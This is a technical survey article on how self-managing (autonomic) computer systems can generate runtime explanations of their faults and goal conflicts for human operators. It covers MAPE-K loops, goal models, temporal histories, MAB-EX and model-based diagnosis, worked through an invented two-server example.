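# Self-explanation in autonomic computing: how systems explain faults and goal conflicts to their operators

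## Autonomic systems, their operators and what counts as an explanation

Autonomic computing is the design of computer systems that manage themselves. People set the goals, such as a maximum response time or a limit on power use, and the system configures, tunes and repairs its own parts to meet them. An operator still supervises the system and can correct or override it, but often sees that a server has gone offline or a service has slowed without seeing why. Research on self-explanation aims to build systems that generate and deliver, while running, an account of why they behaved as they did.

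### Origins

The term "autonomic computing" came from IBM. Paul Horn, then the company's director of research, introduced the idea to the National Academy of Engineering at Harvard University on 8 March 2001, and a month later IBM's server group announced a project on self-managing machines, according to *The dawning of the autonomic computing era* (Ganek and Corbi, 2003). IBM's manifesto, *Autonomic Computing*, followed in October 2001 and identified complexity as the main obstacle to progress in the industry, ahead of chip speed and machine intelligence. Some operating environments already exceeded 30 million lines of code, and the connections between systems required decisions faster than any administrator could make them. IBM modelled its solution on the autonomic nervous system, which regulates heartbeat, digestion and body temperature without conscious effort, and named it after that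 system.

Ganek and Corbi added the commercial case, citing estimates that companies were spending a third to a half of their computing budgets on preventing crashes or recovering from them, and that operator error caused about 40 per cent of outages. They blamed the errors on systems too complex to understand and decisions that staff had to make in seconds, rather than on poor training.

In *The Vision of Autonomic Computing*, IBM researchers Kephart and Chess (2003) turned the manifesto into a research programme with four aims of self-management. Self-configuration means that components install themselves and fit into a running system according to policies that state what its owners want, not how to get it. Self-optimisation means that the system keeps adjusting its settings to run faster or more cheaply. A large database may have hundreds of these settings. Self-healing means detecting,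 diagnosing and repairing local faults in software and hardware. Self-protection means defending against attacks and against failures that spread from one part to the next.

Their example was an accounting system that installs five new software modules, finds faulty output in three of them within minutes and goes back to the old version. It then uses log files and a map of dependencies to work out which module caused the fault, and sends a developer a ticket with the diagnosis. So the idea that a system could explain its own faults was present from the start, though mainly as an aid to repair.

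### A shutdown, once round the loop

An invented example shows how such a system can leave its operator without an explanation. Two servers, A and B, share a load. Their owners have set two goals: latency, the delay before a request is answered, of at most 200 milliseconds (ms), and power consumption of at most 900 watts (W). A manager, the part of the system that monitors and adjusts the rest, works towards both. When B's temperature sensor reads 95 °C, the manager shuts B down. A then has to carry the whole load, and latency rises to 340 ms. The operator sees a missed goal and a server that is off, and asks why. The temperature reading was wrong, but nothing on the operator's screen shows this.

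Kephart and Chess drew the manager as a cycle of four activities around a common store of knowledge. Later authors call it the MAPE-K loop, for monitoring, analysing, planning, executing and knowledge. During monitoring, the manager collects data through sensors, here B's temperature and the cluster's latency and power draw. *Distributed Control Loop Patterns* describes monitoring as finding symptoms and analysis as turning them into a request for change. In its analysis, the manager compares B's 95 °C with the temperature its rules allow and concludes that B must stop. It then plans to send B's requests to A and switch B off afterwards. It executes these steps through what Ganek and Corbi call effectors, the interfaces by which a manager changes the machines. In the next cycle, the manager detects the 340 ms latency, a symptom that it has itself produced.

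The knowledge base in the middle of the loop is the explicit store of facts, rules, goals and assumptions from which the manager reasons. Every phase draws on it and produces something that an answer to the operator might need: the reading, the conclusion, the alternatives that planning rejected, and the commands. A manager can do its job without keeping any of these, but then all that remains visible after the cycle is that B is off.

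The loop also does not guarantee that there is a readable reason to keep. In *Defining Self-adaptive Systems*, Petrovska, Erjiage and Kugele (2025) screened 1,493 papers on systems that adjust themselves and found nine whose main purpose was to give a formal definition. None of these definitions is generally accepted. They criticise MAPE-K for giving its parts little fixed meaning, although it serves as the reference model for self-managing systems of every kind. The analysis phase may be a one-line rule about temperature or a trained neural network, and the rule is much easier to report.

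### What remains for the operator

People still set the goals of a self-managing system. Kephart and Chess warned that such a system removes many small human errors but magnifies any error in its goals, and that people will find these errors very hard to trace and correct because goals act on the machines only indirectly. Even simple goals are hard to state. *Research Challenges of Autonomic Computing* (Kephart, 2005) gives the example of updating an operating system every four months. This looks easy to program, but an update may threaten other software or fall due when the system is too busy to stop. Kephart expected administrators to revise their policies repeatedly, which is hard to do sensibly without seeing what a policy caused.

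Operators see less of what a system does as automation advances. Ganek and Corbi described five stages of this advance. At the basic and managed stages, staff analyse the data and act on it themselves. At the predictive stage, the system recommends an action and a person approves it. At the adaptive stage, the system acts unaided while staff watch results against agreed service levels, and at the autonomic stage, business policies govern the whole operation. The loss of approval after the predictive stage is the important change, because a recommendation has to reach a person before anything happens, which gives the system a natural moment to present its reasons. Without that step, the operator may learn of an action only from its effects. Most technical research concerns systems that act without approval. *Self-Adaptive Systems* (2021), a review of 293 papers, classed 81 per cent of its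 technological papers as closed loops and 18 per cent as having a human in the loop.

Almost two decades before IBM's initiative, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) wrote about process plants and flight decks in *Ironies of Automation*, and argued that the more advanced a control system is, the more crucial the operator's contribution may be. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator an arbitrary collection of remaining tasks, chiefly to monitor the automation and to diagnose faults and take over when it fails. Automation also makes these tasks harder. Knowledge of a process fades without use, and an operator who only minds the automation must act quickly on minimal information, whereas operators who ran a plant by hand would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour early to get a feel for its state. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) restates the difficulty,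 arguing that unskilled supervisors would not know what they were looking at or what to look for.

Bainbridge observed that automatic control can hide a developing failure, because it compensates for each deviation until it no longer can. Bainbridge also observed that an operator who disagrees with a computer's decision cannot trace back through its steps to find the point of disagreement if the computer uses a method that people cannot follow. Where the operator has to check such details, Bainbridge proposed that the computer decide by methods and at a speed that people can follow, even if this makes it less efficient. Self-explanation instead lets the manager keep its fast, efficient method and supply reasons separately, but the operator then judges an account of the decision rather than the decision itself.

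Barrett, Maglio and colleagues applied the argument to computer administration in *Usable Autonomic Computing Systems* (2004). They followed database and web administrators at large service centres in the United States and recorded nearly 200 hours of video. In one case, a misconfigured firewall blocked traffic between two servers. Each component had its own management screen, and the administrators spent hours on a problem that the researchers thought a simple drawing of the whole configuration would have made clear. They argued that automation tends to make such episodes worse. It lowers vigilance, makes operators passive and hides details that designers consider irrelevant, so workload falls in normal running and rises in a crisis. The administrators they watched were running conventional systems, so the warning about autonomic ones is an extrapolation from other kinds of automation, though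 a reasonable one. In their view, an operator in a crisis needs to know what the system is doing, why, and what it will do next.

IBM's own plans conflicted with this. The company wanted to hide complexity in the infrastructure, out of users' sight, and imagined a service provider that automates over 95 per cent of its administration and keeps its administrators for truly exceptional problems, where the hidden detail matters most. Russell, Maglio and colleagues recognised the difficulty early, in *Dealing with Ghosts* (2003). They wrote that nobody imagines excluding people entirely, and asked how users are to understand what an autonomic system is trying to do.

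### What an explanation adds to a log or an alarm

The cluster's operator already has logs and alarms. A log, the running record of events, would contain the temperature reading, the shutdown and the slow responses among thousands of other lines. The operator would have to find these three entries and work out how they are connected. Keeping the log by hand would not help much, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are, as Bainbridge observed. An alarm draws attention to a state, such as latency above 200 ms, but does not identify its cause.

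A readable model is harder to distinguish from an explanation. A decision tree reaches its result through a chain of simple tests, so an engineer can work out how the manager would treat any temperature. But the engineer has to do that reasoning and know which case arose. Ganek and Corbi described a server that comes closer to explaining itself. It predicts a freeze, resets its own memory settings and sends the administrator a report of the action it took, though the report need not include the reason for the action.

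*Self-Explainability in Self-Adaptive and Self-Organising Systems* (Beyer, Wisy and Tomforde, 2026) separates explanations of a model, which describe what a system can and cannot do in general, from explanations of behaviour, which concern a particular action in a particular situation. By its definition, an explanation of behaviour must include the important features that led to the behaviour (its grounds), at least one reason, and the steps that followed. For the cluster, the grounds are that B's sensor read 95 °C. The reason is the manager's rule that a server above its safe temperature must stop. The steps are that the manager moved B's load to A and switched B off, after which latency rose to 340 ms. "Because the sensor read 95 °C and the rule applied" would not meet the definition, since it leaves out the behaviour it should explain.

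Self-explainability is the ability to generate and output such explanations at runtime. The definition allows a separate component to do the explaining, as long as it works as part of the extended system. "Runtime" includes explanations given during the action or shortly after it, as well as long retrospective analyses of complicated failures.

Logging does not count as self-explanation, because it records passively. Nor do methods that only rank a model's inputs by their influence on the output, or most of the simple models that engineers build to imitate a complex one. All of these help an expert, who must do the remaining reasoning. Self-diagnosis alone does not count either, because an autonomic manager could locate a broken sensor and switch to a spare without informing anyone.

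### Six levels, and how few systems climb them

Beyer and colleagues also propose six levels of self-explainability, modelled on the levels of autonomy that engineers already use. Each level includes the abilities of those below it. The last column applies the levels to the invented cluster.

| Level | Name | What the system does | In the cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No explainability | Gives no explanation in the sense of the definition | The console shows B as off |
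| 1 | Explainability | Holds an explanation that someone can retrieve at runtime | The operator asks, and gets the reading, the rule and the steps |
| 2 | Self-explainability | Detects behaviour that needs explaining and explains it unprompted | The same account arrives with the shutdown |
| 3 | Target-specific | Fits explanations to different audiences | Developers get a technical trace, users a short notice about delays |
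| 4 | Adaptable | Improves explanations by itself, or elaborates on request | The operator asks a follow-up about the sensor and gets an answer |
| 5 | Full | Explains all behaviour, past, present, future and hypothetical | The operator asks what would happen if B came back now |

The review's search of four digital libraries in April 2025 returned 507 papers. Screening titles, abstracts and keywords left 154, and a full reading left 105. Only 24 of those met the definition, which Beyer and colleagues say they applied with some flexibility. Eleven of the 24 present concepts or theories, so their levels describe what they aim for. The other thirteen present realised systems, eight at Level 1 and five at Level 2.

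Even the Level 2 systems are modest. One detects odd behaviour in a model car and attributes it to one of several causes it has learned, and another is a smart-home demonstration. The review identifies only one design at Level 4 but is inconsistent about which. Its text names MAB-EX, an explanation architecture that adapts the MAPE loop, while its table of studies lists MAB-EX at Level 3 and a proposal by Drechsler and colleagues at Level 4.

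The figure of 24 is approximate. The search used terms such as "self-explanation" and "self-diagnosis", so it could miss systems that do the same work under another name, and it did not cover anything published after April 2025. The ceiling at Level 2 is also partly a result of the scale, because a system that answers every question well, but only when asked, counts as Level 1 at best. The operator of the cluster, who has already asked, may find a good answer more useful than an unprompted message that gives the wrong reason.

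A message can give the wrong reason and still rank high on these levels. The levels measure initiative and reach, and their description mentions truth only at the top, where Beyer and colleagues hope for an "honest" insight into a system's reasons. They also hold that an explainer need not always look inside the system, since it may be enough to capture the current state and anticipate the reasoning. A component outside the manager could therefore report that B overheated and that the manager moved its load and shut it down to protect it. That message has grounds, a reason and steps, and it could arrive unprompted, but it is false. A faithful explanation reports the causes that produced the behaviour, which here are that the sensor read 95 °C and the manager assumed the sensor was right. An operator who received the false message would look for a broken fan, while one who received the faithful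 explanation might check the sensor. The manager can give the faithful explanation only if its knowledge base stores the reading, the rule and the assumption separately.

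## The stored knowledge from which explanations are built

An operator who asks why server B is off needs the relevant information in a form they can use. *Explainable Software for Cyber-Physical Systems (ES4CPS)*, a seminar report edited by Greenyer, Lochau and Vogel (2019), distinguishes an explanation's information from its form. Its example is a navigation system that routes a car off a motorway and back on at the next opportunity because a traffic message reported an accident on the stretch between. The full message log explains the detour to an engineer, while a driver needs a symbol on the map or a line of text, but all of these carry the same information. If the system had discarded the message, it could not explain the detour in any form.

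A self-managing system can answer "why" questions only if it stores its structure (which parts exist and how they depend on each other), its goals, its assumptions, and a history that links each observation to the decision it led to. In most systems, the goals are in design documents, the assumptions are known only to the developers, and the history is a log that doesn't link observations to decisions. Researchers working on self-explanation try to turn all of this into data that the system can read while it runs.

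### Goals, alternatives and claims

A goal model links a system's goals to the alternative ways of achieving them. Bencomo, Welsh and colleagues (2012), in *Self-explanation in Adaptive Systems*, proposed keeping such a model in memory at runtime and deriving explanations from it. Their introductory example is a robot vacuum cleaner that can achieve its main goal, a clean apartment, by cleaning either at night or when the apartment is empty. Night cleaning uses cheaper electricity, but an occupant who gets up may trip over the robot. Cleaning when the apartment is empty removes that hazard but is more expensive if the occupants are out only by day. Each alternative helps one requirement and hurts the other, so the model alone gives no reason to prefer either.

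The developers break the tie with a claim, a recorded assumption that justifies one alternative over another. Here the claim "no tripping hazard" cancels the mark against night cleaning, which they then choose for its lower cost.

Nobody can verify this claim before the robot is in someone's home. The developers therefore split it into smaller claims until each is something the robot can check, something they take as given, or a risk they accept. For example, "no tripping hazard" holds if nobody is in the room and nothing has knocked the robot. The robot treats a steady light level as a sign that the room is empty, and uses its motion sensor to detect knocks. When a light comes on, the claim about the light fails, and so does "no tripping hazard", which depends on it. The robot then re-evaluates its goals without that claim and switches to cleaning when the apartment is empty. Withdrawing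 a contradicted assumption is this simple only because the claims form a neat hierarchy.

The same structure supplies the explanation if the owners complain about their electricity bill. Tracing back from the daytime cleaning leads to the requirement to avoid tripping people, then to the failed claim, and then to the lights that keep coming on at night. In Bencomo and colleagues' scenario, the owners understand this but still dislike the cost. The developers look up how often the lights have interrupted the robot and change it to try again the next night before it gives up on night cleaning. Unlike a log, an explanation based on requirements could let support staff answer the owners without a developer.

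Bencomo and colleagues condense the approach into a formula:

why = {what, how, history}

"What" is the observed behaviour, "how" is the way the system was meeting its requirements, and "history" is the record of its past adaptations. The formula does not specify how to combine the three.

### The flood-warning experiment

The experiments used GridStix, a network of sensor nodes that measured river depth and flow to predict floods. One installation, on the River Ribble in north-west England, had 14 nodes powered by batteries and solar panels. The network had to save energy and stay connected when nodes failed. In laboratory tests, WiFi gave the data more routes to the gateway than Bluetooth but used more power. The designers therefore chose WiFi for high water and floods, and recorded the claim that Bluetooth was too risky. On the river, the banks, rain and trees absorbed radio signals, which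 cast doubt on the laboratory figures.

With the labels simplified, the claim has this form:

Bluetooth too risky ⇔ (D ∨ R) ∧ (F ∨ ¬E)

D means that the river is above a safe depth, and R that it will soon rise above it. F means that Bluetooth has fragmented the network more than WiFi has, and E that there are enough data to compare the two. During a flood, the claim is overturned only when F is false and E is true, so the cautious assumption stands when there are too few data. Bencomo and colleagues write that any one failed component would overturn the claim, but their formula does not support this.

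The Ribble installation no longer existed, so the researchers built a simulator from the months of data it had collected. They compared the original network with a version that monitored its claims. They varied the cloud cover over the solar panels and averaged the results of three runs. At 30 per cent cloud, the original failed after about 180 hours and the version with claims after about 250. Above roughly 40 per cent cloud, the claims brought no benefit.

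The "what" of the explanation is the longer life, and the "how" is that the network had replaced WiFi with Bluetooth in high water and floods. The history contains the measurements that falsified the claim about fragmentation. Without this claim, the goal model favoured Bluetooth, so the network reconfigured itself. The trace therefore links the surprising result to the abandoned assumption, and that assumption to the requirements for energy and resilience.

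The hours measure how well the network adapted, not how good the explanation was. The researchers pieced the explanation together from the records, and no operator had to use it. Beyer and colleagues class the work as purely conceptual, which is accurate for the explanations but overlooks the simulated adaptation. In a 2014 follow-up, *Self-explanation in adaptive systems based on runtime goal-based models*, Welsh, Bencomo and colleagues analysed the runtime models to produce an explanation in a domain-specific language, a small formal notation designed for one purpose. This method is closer to self-explanation in the strict sense, although an operator would still need the notation translated into a readable form.

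### A history that can answer questions

Operators cannot use the current goal model to answer questions about patterns over time. *Temporal Models for History-Aware Explainability in Self-Adaptive Systems* (Parra Ullauri, 2022) starts from the philosopher David Lewis's view that to explain an event is to give some information about its causal history. The thesis adds long-term memory to a runtime model, a data structure that represents the running system and changes with it. At each time step, the latest state goes into a temporal graph database, which records how entities and the links between them appear, change and disappear. The database stores only what changed, so periods with little change take up little space and no information is lost.

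The records follow a common schema. Each decision links to the observation behind it and to the action chosen, and each observation links to its measurements. A query language adds conditions such as "always", "never", "since" and "until". One query in the thesis checks whether a traffic light ever let more than five vehicles through during a yellow phase. The cluster's operator could similarly check whether B's sensor had ever read above 90 °C before, or whether latency had exceeded 200 ms after every earlier shutdown.

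Parra Ullauri tried this on a simulated system that keeps copies of data on distant servers. The system switches between a cheaper network layout with few links and a more reliable one with spare links. Because it plans several steps ahead, it may accept a loss now for a gain later, which can look like a mistake. A query over 2,000 time steps found 29 such decisions. After the system chose the cheaper layout at step 719, the estimated satisfaction of the reliability requirement dropped from 0.852 to 0.841, then rose to 0.943 by step 722, past its threshold. An operator who saw only the drop might have intervened. However, the query selects drops followed by a recovery, so it would also find recoveries that happened by luck. To show that the system chose the layout for the later gain, the history would also need to include the system's forecast at step 719.

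The thesis sets out four levels of using the system's history and implements three. At the forensic level, the developer queries the history after the run has ended. At the live level, queries run alongside the system. At the third level, a person can also change the system's priorities. In the demonstration, data losses began at step 324, but the system kept the lower-cost layout because its original preferences favoured it. A chart of the history showed reliability below its target. At step 646 a user raised the priority of reliability. Average reliability then met its target, and cost and performance still met theirs. The fourth level, where the system uses its own history to make decisions, remains a plan. The demonstration shows that the mechanism works, but Parra Ullauri leaves open how well people understand the explanations.

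### The entries behind one shutdown

The core schema in the thesis has no entry for an assumption. A history of the cluster that used only this schema would link the shutdown to the reading of 95 °C, but would not show that the manager had assumed the sensor was reliable. A claim, as Bencomo and colleagues use the term, can record that assumption. With both the schema and claims, the cluster's knowledge base could contain the entries below.

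| No. | Kind | Entry | Rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Structure | A and B share the load, and a sensor reports B's temperature | – |
| 2 | Goal | Latency of at most 200 ms | – |
| 3 | Goal | Power consumption of at most 900 W | – |
| 4 | Rule | A server above its safe temperature must stop | – |
| 5 | Assumption | B's sensor reads correctly | 1 |
| 6 | Observation | B's sensor reads 95 °C | 1 |
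| 7 | Conclusion | B is above its safe temperature | 5, 6 |
| 8 | Decision | Move B's load to A and switch B off, rather than leave B running | 4, 7 |
| 9 | Observation | Latency is 340 ms, above the limit in entry 2 | 2 |
| 10 | Causal link | Latency rose because A carries the whole load | 1, 8, 9 |

The manager can answer by using the last column to trace the missed latency goal back through entries 10 and 8 to the conclusion that B was too hot, and from there to the reading and the assumption. Without entries 5 and 6, the trail would end at the false report that B overheated. The manager could also test the assumption if its developers had given it a claim to monitor, such as "B's temperature never jumps by 40 degrees within a second".

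### MAB-EX, from monitoring to message

An explanation system still has to find the relevant entries in its stored knowledge and turn them into a message. *Towards Self-Explainable Cyber-Physical Systems* (Blumreiter, Greenyer and colleagues, 2019) proposes a general procedure, MAB-EX (monitor, analyse, build, explain). Developers can attach it to any computing system, including one that does not adapt itself.

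During monitoring, the explainer collects sensor data and the controller's commands, and possibly earlier explanations and the user's reactions to them. It then determines whether anything needs explaining, either because someone has asked or because the system's behaviour differs from what the explainer has observed before. It builds the explanation by extracting the possible causes from an explanation model, which connects events with the system's reactions to them. In the last phase, it converts the result from an internal format into text, a picture, speech or a message to another machine, using a recipient model that describes what the audience knows and prefers.

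In the worked example, a car has to stop at roadworks, although the obstruction is in the opposite lane and the road ahead looks free. A controller at the site decides which cars may enter the narrow section. The explainer monitors the car's lane and the controller's response, and an explanation is needed when the controller refuses entry from that lane. Blumreiter and colleagues describe two ways to build the explanation.

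One approach uses a tree of causes. Its root is the event "vehicle stops", and each branch holds a possible reason, a condition that the explainer can check against the system's variables, and a ready-made sentence. Deeper branches give more detail. The other approach uses executable scenarios, which are rules about what the controller must or must not do after certain events, each with an explanatory sentence attached. In the roadworks example, two rules forbid entry, one because cars are coming through from the other side and the other because an emergency vehicle has registered. The explainer joins the two sentences into one message. If the driver asks why a priority vehicle is registered, the explainer searches past states for the event that made this true.

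These methods differ in how faithful their explanations can be. Developers can build a tree without touching the system's internals, which Blumreiter and colleagues consider an advantage. But a condition that holds shows only that a reason is plausible. For the cluster, a tree that gives "server overheated" as the reason whenever the temperature is above the limit would match the 95 °C and produce the false message. Scenarios can serve as the controller's actual code, and the explanation then cites a rule that the controller applied. Even then, a developer writes the attached sentence, and could write "overheated" where the rule only compares a reading with a limit.

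The paper works through the example and gives extracts of the scenarios, but reports no measurements. Beyer and colleagues describe MAB-EX as still largely conceptual, with a partial prototype.

### Local components and a Spotlight

A single explanation model is hard to build for a home in which the heating, blinds and lamps have separate controllers. In *A Decentralized Explanatory System for Intelligent Cyber-Physical Systems*, Houzé, Dessalles and colleagues (2022) write that residents still expect one coherent account, as if a single agent ran everything. In their design, specialist components explain the parts they have knowledge of, and a central component, Spotlight, combines the partial explanations.

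The steps are clearest in *A generic and modular reference architecture for self-explainable smart homes* (Houzé, Diaconescu and colleagues, 2022). A local explanatory component monitors the variables of its own device, such as a thermometer's reading, and translates them into events and predicates (statements that are true or false, such as "the living room is cold"). Events and predicates have the same form for every device, so components from different makers can exchange them. Spotlight coordinates the local components and assembles their contributions, but contains no knowledge of particular devices. If a resident asks why the living room is cold, the heater's component might report that the heater is off, and the window's component that the window is open. Spotlight would then have to connect these two facts.

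The translation into predicates can change with the circumstances. A temperature that counts as cold in July may be normal in January, and people differ on what counts as cold. Keeping the translation in the local component lets developers adjust it without changing Spotlight. Spotlight also needs a way to choose among the many events that a home records. *What Should I Notice?* (Houzé, Dessalles and colleagues, 2022) proposes scoring events by how memorable they are, so that the system can consider the most memorable ones first as possible causes.

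The researchers built a proof of concept for a smart home and evaluated it qualitatively. The later version ran on a physical model of a house fitted with sensors and handled several realistic scenarios involving different kinds of devices, devices that come and go, and words whose meaning shifts. This shows that the parts can work together on a small scale, and the researchers call it an initial stepping stone.

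In the cluster, the translation step could lose the decisive detail. If B's local component translates 95 °C into "B is too hot", every other component receives that conclusion without the assumption that the sensor is right, and Spotlight can only repeat the error. To avoid this, the predicate would have to be "B's sensor reads above the limit", with trust in the sensor as a separate statement.

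### Gaps, drift and upkeep

Explicit models contain only what someone put into them. Blumreiter and colleagues acknowledge that trees of causes require developers to know in advance which events can happen and why. Bencomo and colleagues restrict their method to changes that developers can at least foresee as possible, and to a fixed set of alternatives that the system chooses from at runtime. They leave alternatives that arise while the system runs to further research. A controller trained on data may have no written rules or claims to store.

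MAB-EX addresses this with a model-learning component that extends the explanation model when unfamiliar behaviour occurs. If a self-driving car makes an emergency manoeuvre in sudden extreme weather and the model does not cover it, the car cannot explain the manoeuvre at once. A learning algorithm or a human expert adds the case, and the explanation becomes available afterwards or the next time. This helps when the explainer finds no match, but not when a wrong entry matches, because the gap is then hidden. For example, a tree with a branch for overheating but none for a faulty sensor would produce an answer about B without any sign that something was missing.

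A model can also become outdated as the system changes. In a home, this happens whenever someone adds or updates a device. Houzé and colleagues address this by letting local components change along with the devices they cover. Schwammberger, whose work Beyer and colleagues review, proposes a theoretical concept for adapting a diagram of causes at runtime.

The stronger remedy is to use the same model to run the system and to explain it. The goal model in GridStix selected the radio technology, so tracing through it gives the actual reasons for the choice. The same is true of the executable scenarios of MAB-EX when they serve as the controller's code. A separate explanation layer can differ from the system, so it needs regular checks against it. Sharing one model keeps the explanation consistent with the manager's reasoning, but both can still be wrong about the world, as they were when the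 cluster's manager reasoned from 95 °C.

Maintaining the stored knowledge takes labour and computing power. Neither Bencomo and colleagues nor Blumreiter and colleagues report how long their models took to build. Parra Ullauri's program for converting logs had 381 lines of code, and a single query for short-term losses with later gains took 39 lines, which is modest for a developer but too much for an operator in a hurry. Drechsler and colleagues, also covered in the review, propose reusing the abstract model that engineers often create during design. The work of building it would then serve two purposes, though their proposal is still highly conceptual. In large systems such as smart grids, both the explanations and the process of producing them become unwieldy. Diaconescu, Houzé and colleagues, in *Multi-scale model-based explanations for cyber-physical systems*, suggest modelling and explaining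 such systems at several scales. Explanations at a coarse scale are shorter but may not show a single faulty sensor.

Parra Ullauri measured the storage and time needed to keep and query a system's history as a temporal graph. In the forensic test, 536 kilobytes of logs became a graph of 31 megabytes, nearly sixty times as large. In the live test, the simulation would have taken about 37.5 minutes by itself, and regular queries over the whole history raised this to 43.5 minutes. When the system marked moments of interest as they occurred and the query went straight to them, the total fell to 38.4 minutes. The markers save time without deleting anything, but someone has to define the moments of interest beforehand.

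Storage still grows with every change. Parra Ullauri considers keeping only a recent window, storing every nth step, or storing only certain situations, and warns that queries would then cover less of the past or give approximate answers. Deleting records is riskier for explanation than for most other uses because nobody can be sure which reading an operator will ask about. If the cluster's manager had kept only its decisions and missed goals, it would have a record of the shutdown and the 340 ms but not of the 95 °C reading.

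## From a symptom to a named fault

The cluster's knowledge base records that the manager assumed B's sensor was right, but not whether the assumption was true. To find out, the manager has to trace the symptom back to the fault that caused it. Haydarlou (2011), in *Towards Use-Case Driven Self-Management of Distributed Systems*, adds a diagnoser between the manager's analysis and planning to do this.

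A diagnoser can use rules drawn from experience, such as "when a server overheats, the fan has usually failed". For B, this rule would identify the wrong part. An alternative, model-based diagnosis, needs only a description of how a system is built and how its parts behave when healthy. Reiter (1987) formalised this approach in *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles*. In *Diagnosing Multiple Faults*, de Kleer and Williams (1987) independently developed much the same method and built it into a program, the General Diagnostic Engine (GDE), which they tested on digital circuits.

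### Conflict sets and minimal diagnoses

The diagnoser first assumes that every component is healthy and predicts what it should observe. For server B, the relevant components are the temperature sensor, the fan, the power meter and a second temperature probe. When the sensor read 95 °C, the power meter showed a load at which a working fan keeps B cool. If the sensor, fan and meter were all healthy, B would have been hot and cool at once, so at least one of them is faulty.

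Reiter calls such a group a conflict set. In the notation of the theory, SD is the description of the system, OBS is the set of observations, and AB(c) means that component c is abnormal. The components c₁ to cₖ form a conflict set if the following statements contradict each other:

SD ∪ OBS ∪ {¬AB(c₁), …, ¬AB(cₖ)}

The manager then looks up the second probe's reading from the same moment, which is 55 °C. Two working thermometers on one server cannot differ by 40 degrees, so the sensor and the probe form another conflict set.

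A diagnosis is a set of components, none of them unnecessary, whose failure would remove every contradiction. A hitting set shares at least one member with every conflict set, and it is minimal if removing any member would leave some conflict set with no shared member. Reiter proved that the diagnoses are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the conflict sets. *How should I compute my candidates?* (2022) still relies on this result.

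The sensor belongs to both conflict sets, so {sensor} is a diagnosis by itself. If the sensor is healthy, the probe must be faulty to explain the second conflict, and the fan or the meter must be faulty to explain the first. The other two diagnoses are therefore {fan, probe} and {meter, probe}. The set {sensor, fan} also contains a component from each conflict set, but it isn't minimal because the sensor alone is enough.

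Reiter's algorithm finds these sets by growing a tree. Its root could be the conflict set {sensor, probe}, with one branch for each member. The sensor branch ends there because the sensor is in every conflict set. The probe is not in {sensor, fan, meter}, so its branch splits into three more. The algorithm closes the first of these because {probe, sensor} contains {sensor}, a diagnosis it already has. The other two end in the remaining diagnoses, {probe, fan} and {probe, meter}. The algorithm works through the tree level by level, so it finds diagnoses with fewer faults first. Greiner, Smith and Wilkerson later found that the published algorithm could miss diagnoses in some cases, and supplied a corrected version with a proof.

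The probe's 55 °C reading would never set off an alarm, but it is the evidence that singles out the sensor. A normal reading plays the same role in the main example of de Kleer and Williams. Three multipliers feed two adders that should both output 12, but the first outputs 10 and the second 12. If the first adder and the first multiplier are working, the middle multiplier, which feeds both adders, must have supplied 4 instead of 6. The second adder should then have output 10 as well, so its apparently correct 12 creates a second conflict set.

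### Weighing the three diagnoses

GDE ranks diagnoses by Bayes' rule, which combines the prior probability of each diagnosis, meaning how probable it was before the observations, with how well it predicts them. GDE assumes that components fail independently, so the prior probability of a diagnosis is the product of the fault rates of its faulty components and, for each healthy component, one minus its fault rate. In the cluster, suppose the sensor and the probe each have a fault rate of 2 per cent, and the fan and the meter each have a fault rate of 1 per cent.

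| Diagnosis | What would have happened | Prior probability | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| {sensor} | B was cool and the sensor misread it | 0.02 × 0.98 × 0.99 × 0.99 ≈ 0.0192 | 98% |
| {fan, probe} | The fan failed, B was hot and the probe misread it | 0.01 × 0.02 × 0.98 × 0.99 ≈ 0.0002 | 1% |
| {meter, probe} | B was hot from a heavier load than the meter showed, and the probe misread it | 0.01 × 0.02 × 0.98 × 0.99 ≈ 0.0002 | 1% |

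The shares come from dividing each prior by the sum of all three, which assumes that the three diagnoses predict the readings equally well. The sensor fault is 99 times as probable as either pair, so a pair would have to predict the readings 99 times better to be equally probable. The result also depends on the fault rates. If the sensor's fault rate were only 0.1 per cent, its share would fall to 71 per cent.

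GDE also counts larger sets of faults, such as {sensor, fan}. When these are included, the probability that the sensor is the only fault falls to about 94 per cent, but the probability that it is faulty, alone or with other parts, remains 98 per cent.

The same probabilities help GDE choose the next measurement. It selects the one expected to leave the least uncertainty, calculated as entropy, which is usually a measurement whose possible results are equally likely. Before the manager looked up the probe's reading, the only conflict set was {sensor, fan, meter}. The sensor then had about 50 per cent of the probability, and the fan and the meter about 25 per cent each. A healthy probe would show a cool server if the sensor was at fault and a hot one otherwise, so its reading would split the probability evenly. Inspecting the fan would have split it 25 to 75 and required someone to go to the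 machine.

### From the computation to an explanation

GDE avoids repeating inferences by labeling each value with the components it depends on. These labels can also supply the reasons in an explanation. In the cluster, "B is at 95 °C" depends on the sensor, "B is cool" on the fan and the meter, and "B is at 55 °C" on the probe. When two values contradict each other, their combined labels form a conflict set, so the manager can always report which readings disagreed and which components it had to assume were working to detect the conflict.

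Reiter also proved that the faults in a diagnosis follow logically if all the other components are working. If the fan, the meter and the probe are working, the sensor must be faulty. An operator who doubts the diagnosis therefore knows which three parts to check.

The computation rejects rival diagnoses on two different grounds. A failed fan alone is impossible under the model, because the sensor and the probe would both be healthy and still differ by 40 degrees. A failed fan together with a failed probe is possible but improbable. The difference matters to an operator who has just heard that somebody was working on B's fan and probe that morning, because this news makes the pair more probable but does nothing for the fan alone. A message based on the computation could read:

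"B's temperature sensor is probably faulty (98%). It read 95 °C while a second probe read 55 °C, at a load where a working fan keeps B cool. A failed fan alone would not explain the second probe's reading. A failed fan and a failed probe together would, but that is about 99 times less likely than a faulty sensor."

Both 1987 papers aim to locate faults, so turning the labels into sentences is an extra step. The message also leaves out that B is off because the manager relied on the sensor at the time. The manager still has to withdraw the conclusion that B overheated, along with everything that depended on it.

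### Faults as events in the past

The diagnosis {sensor} identifies a component but not what happened to it. Balduccini and Gelfond (2003), in *Diagnostic reasoning with A-Prolog*, explain a fault by a past event that nobody observed. Their program keeps a history of its actions and observations, along with a model of how actions and outside events change the system. If new observations contradict the history, the program searches for unobserved events that would resolve the contradiction. They describe this search as planning in the past.

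In one example, closing a switch should activate a relay, which closes a second switch and lights a bulb. The program closes the first switch, but the bulb stays dark. The bulb could have broken, or a power surge could have damaged the relay, along with the bulb if it had no surge protection. If the bulb was protected, there are three possible explanations: the bulb broke, a surge damaged the relay, or both. The program tests the suspected components and rules out any explanation that includes a fault in a component that works.

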